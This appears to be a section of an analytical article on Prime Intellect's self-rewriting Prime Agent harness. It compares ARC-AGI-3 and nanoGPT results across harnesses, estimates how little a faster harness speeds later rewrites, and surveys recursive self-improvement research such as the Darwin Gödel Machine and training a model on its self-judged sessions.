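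机器之心's *开源Agent框架刷爆ARC-AGI-3，「自我改进」的RLM harness引争议* (2026) reports that Peter Wang, a co-founder of Shortcut AI, copied the repository the day after the launch and raised two objections. Wang found that the code limited subagents to one level. Wang thought the hard part of a recursive system was going deeper, where costs multiply and details get lost as agents pass a task along. With only one level, Wang considered Prime Agent a sturdy system for running subagents, but not so different from many existing harnesses.

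Prime Intellect doesn't seem to have answered Wang publicly. The rewrite's three-level session trees partly address this objection because they show that Prime Agent can run a deeper tree, but they don't show that the extra levels helped.

Wang also objected that the 95.5% comes from the public games. An agent starts each game without knowing the rules, but developers can study the games and adjust their prompts and tools to suit them. Karten and colleagues say the only thing they changed for ARC-AGI-3 was the task prompt, which they based on one from another research project. This makes deliberate tuning less likely, but a prompt that worked well on the public games may still do worse on new ones.

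High scores on the public games were also not new. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three other harnesses that scored between 99% and 100% in July, before Prime Agent's launch. Continual Harness, the earlier system from which Prime Agent takes its self-editing notes, scored 20.5% in June. It could also rewrite its basic policy, so being able to edit itself was evidently not enough for a high score. But developers report these scores themselves, and most entries don't name the model, so readers can't tell whether a high score came from the harness or the model.

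### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides better evidence. It reports tests of one model in two harnesses on games that developers can't study in advance. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. In the standard harness, if the model works out on move 12 that a blue block opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to work this out again on move 30.

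| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

The gap is largest when the model reasons least, perhaps because it then has more trouble recovering what it has lost. The tests were also cheaper with the adapter, costing about $19,000 at medium effort, compared with $48,000 without it.

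The difference between the harnesses is fairly simple. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 from keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. Much of Prime Agent's gain may come from giving the model reliable access to its earlier work, with subagents and `/refine` contributing less. Testing this would require turning these features off one at a time.

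A bad harness can hide much of what a model can do, but even a good harness only works well with a capable model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. With an adapter, Astra rose to 100% and Gemini to 97.5%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in giving the harness nearly all the credit, because models also differ widely within the same harness.

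### Little difference in nanoGPT

On nanoGPT, the task of training a small language model in fewer steps, the final records differed little between harnesses compared with the noise. Karten and colleagues tested Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, each in Prime Agent and in one other harness. They counted a record only if it held up on average over eight training runs with different random starting points.

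The harness did change how the models worked. In Prime Agent, they more often tested ideas in Python before starting a training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this about six times as often per training run as it did in Claude Code. Kimi K3 wrote itself a function for launching experiments and used it for about 90 preliminary tests and all 19 of its confirmed records. In its developer's own harness, it edited the files directly and wrote no such function. These habits didn't lead to clearly better records, though they look sensible.

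A likely explanation is that forgetting hurts a model's results on ARC-AGI-3, while nanoGPT depends more on good ideas about training. The paper's GPU programming task also showed no large gap between harnesses. So there is probably a lot to gain from fixing a harness that hinders the model, and much less from improving one that already works. The port was meant to leave the model's working conditions unchanged, so it could bring neither kind of gain, except where the old program crashed or ran out of memory.

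### Whether a faster harness speeds up the next rewrite

A faster harness could in principle start a feedback loop in which Prime Agent makes itself faster, the faster version finishes the next rewrite sooner, and so on. Whether this works depends on how much of a rewrite's time the harness takes up.

| Part of the next rewrite | What mainly limits it | What the Rust version could change |
|---|---|---|
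| Starting agents | the harness and the Python kernels | a small saving for each agent |
| Running many agents at once | memory, processors and the order of tasks | more agents per machine |
| Planning, writing and reviewing | the model's speed | less text to read, thanks to smaller files |
| Compiling and testing | the compiler and the sandboxes | fewer parts to recompile after a change |
| Priorities and checks | people | very little |

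If each of the 2,209 agents needed a cold start, the new version would save 0.68 seconds on each, or about 25 minutes in total. The real saving would be smaller, because subagents start under a daemon that is already running, and many start at the same time. Lower memory use helps more, but a company short of memory can also rent another machine, and extra agents don't shorten the longest chain of dependent tasks.

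If the harness accounted for 1% of the two weeks, or 3.4 hours, making it 14 times faster would save about 3.1 hours. Making it another 14 times faster would save only 13 minutes more. Repeated self-improvement would soon save very little time, because each speedup leaves less harness time to cut. The 1% is a guess, but the savings would shrink in the same way for any small share.

The performance work is also hard to justify as part of the loop, because it used 35.7 billion tokens, about 16% of the total. To make up for that in the next rewrite alone, the new version would have to save as many tokens, and starting faster saves none. The tuning makes sense for Prime Agent's users, who start the program far more often than the company rewrites it.

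Other results of the project could help more. Once Prime Agent includes the four-agent workflow, the next team won't have to design it again. The parity tests are also reusable, at least where behaviour should stay the same.

The recorded sessions may be the most valuable result because they could help train a model. Karten and colleagues expect that training models and harnesses together will become the main source of new abilities in long tasks. A trained model that needed 20% fewer turns would process about 36% fewer tokens if its context grew steadily without compaction, because total tokens would then grow with the square of the number of turns. But this gain would come from training the model, and the rewrite would supply only some of the data.

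### Systems that search for better versions of themselves

Some researchers have agents rewrite their harness specifically to make it more capable. The best-known early example is the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the resulting variants.

Suppose a variant of the agent adds line numbers to the code it shows the model, and it then solves 48 of 100 test tasks where the original solved 40. A system that searches for ability would have a reason to keep the variant, ideally after more tests to rule out luck. Prime Intellect's parity checks would report a difference from the original. The company's agents did search among versions of their own program during the performance work, but for speed and lower memory use.

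Newer systems change other parts of the process. In Bilevel Autoresearch, which Yu and colleagues also describe, one research loop writes new search procedures for another. A better procedure can make all later searches more productive, so it can contribute more to further improvement than a faster launch can. SIA, a 2026 system listed in Morning Singularity Digest (2026), updates both its harness and its model's weights.

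In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the harness fixed and trained the model. Copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, carried out research tasks, judged the results and revised the instructions for dividing the work among subagents. The researchers then removed those instructions from the prompts and trained the model on the sessions it had judged best, so that it would learn to organise the work without them. The improved model took over all three roles in the next cycle.

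After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four research benchmarks. That range doesn't cover the study's two programming benchmarks. On the three test tasks the researchers had set aside, a stronger outside model rated the updated model's work above the original model's 69.9% of the time.

Here the feedback is real, because the trained model also got better at improving itself. It was faster at finding good ways to divide tasks, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%. Two cycles are too few to tell whether the gains would continue, shrink or stop.
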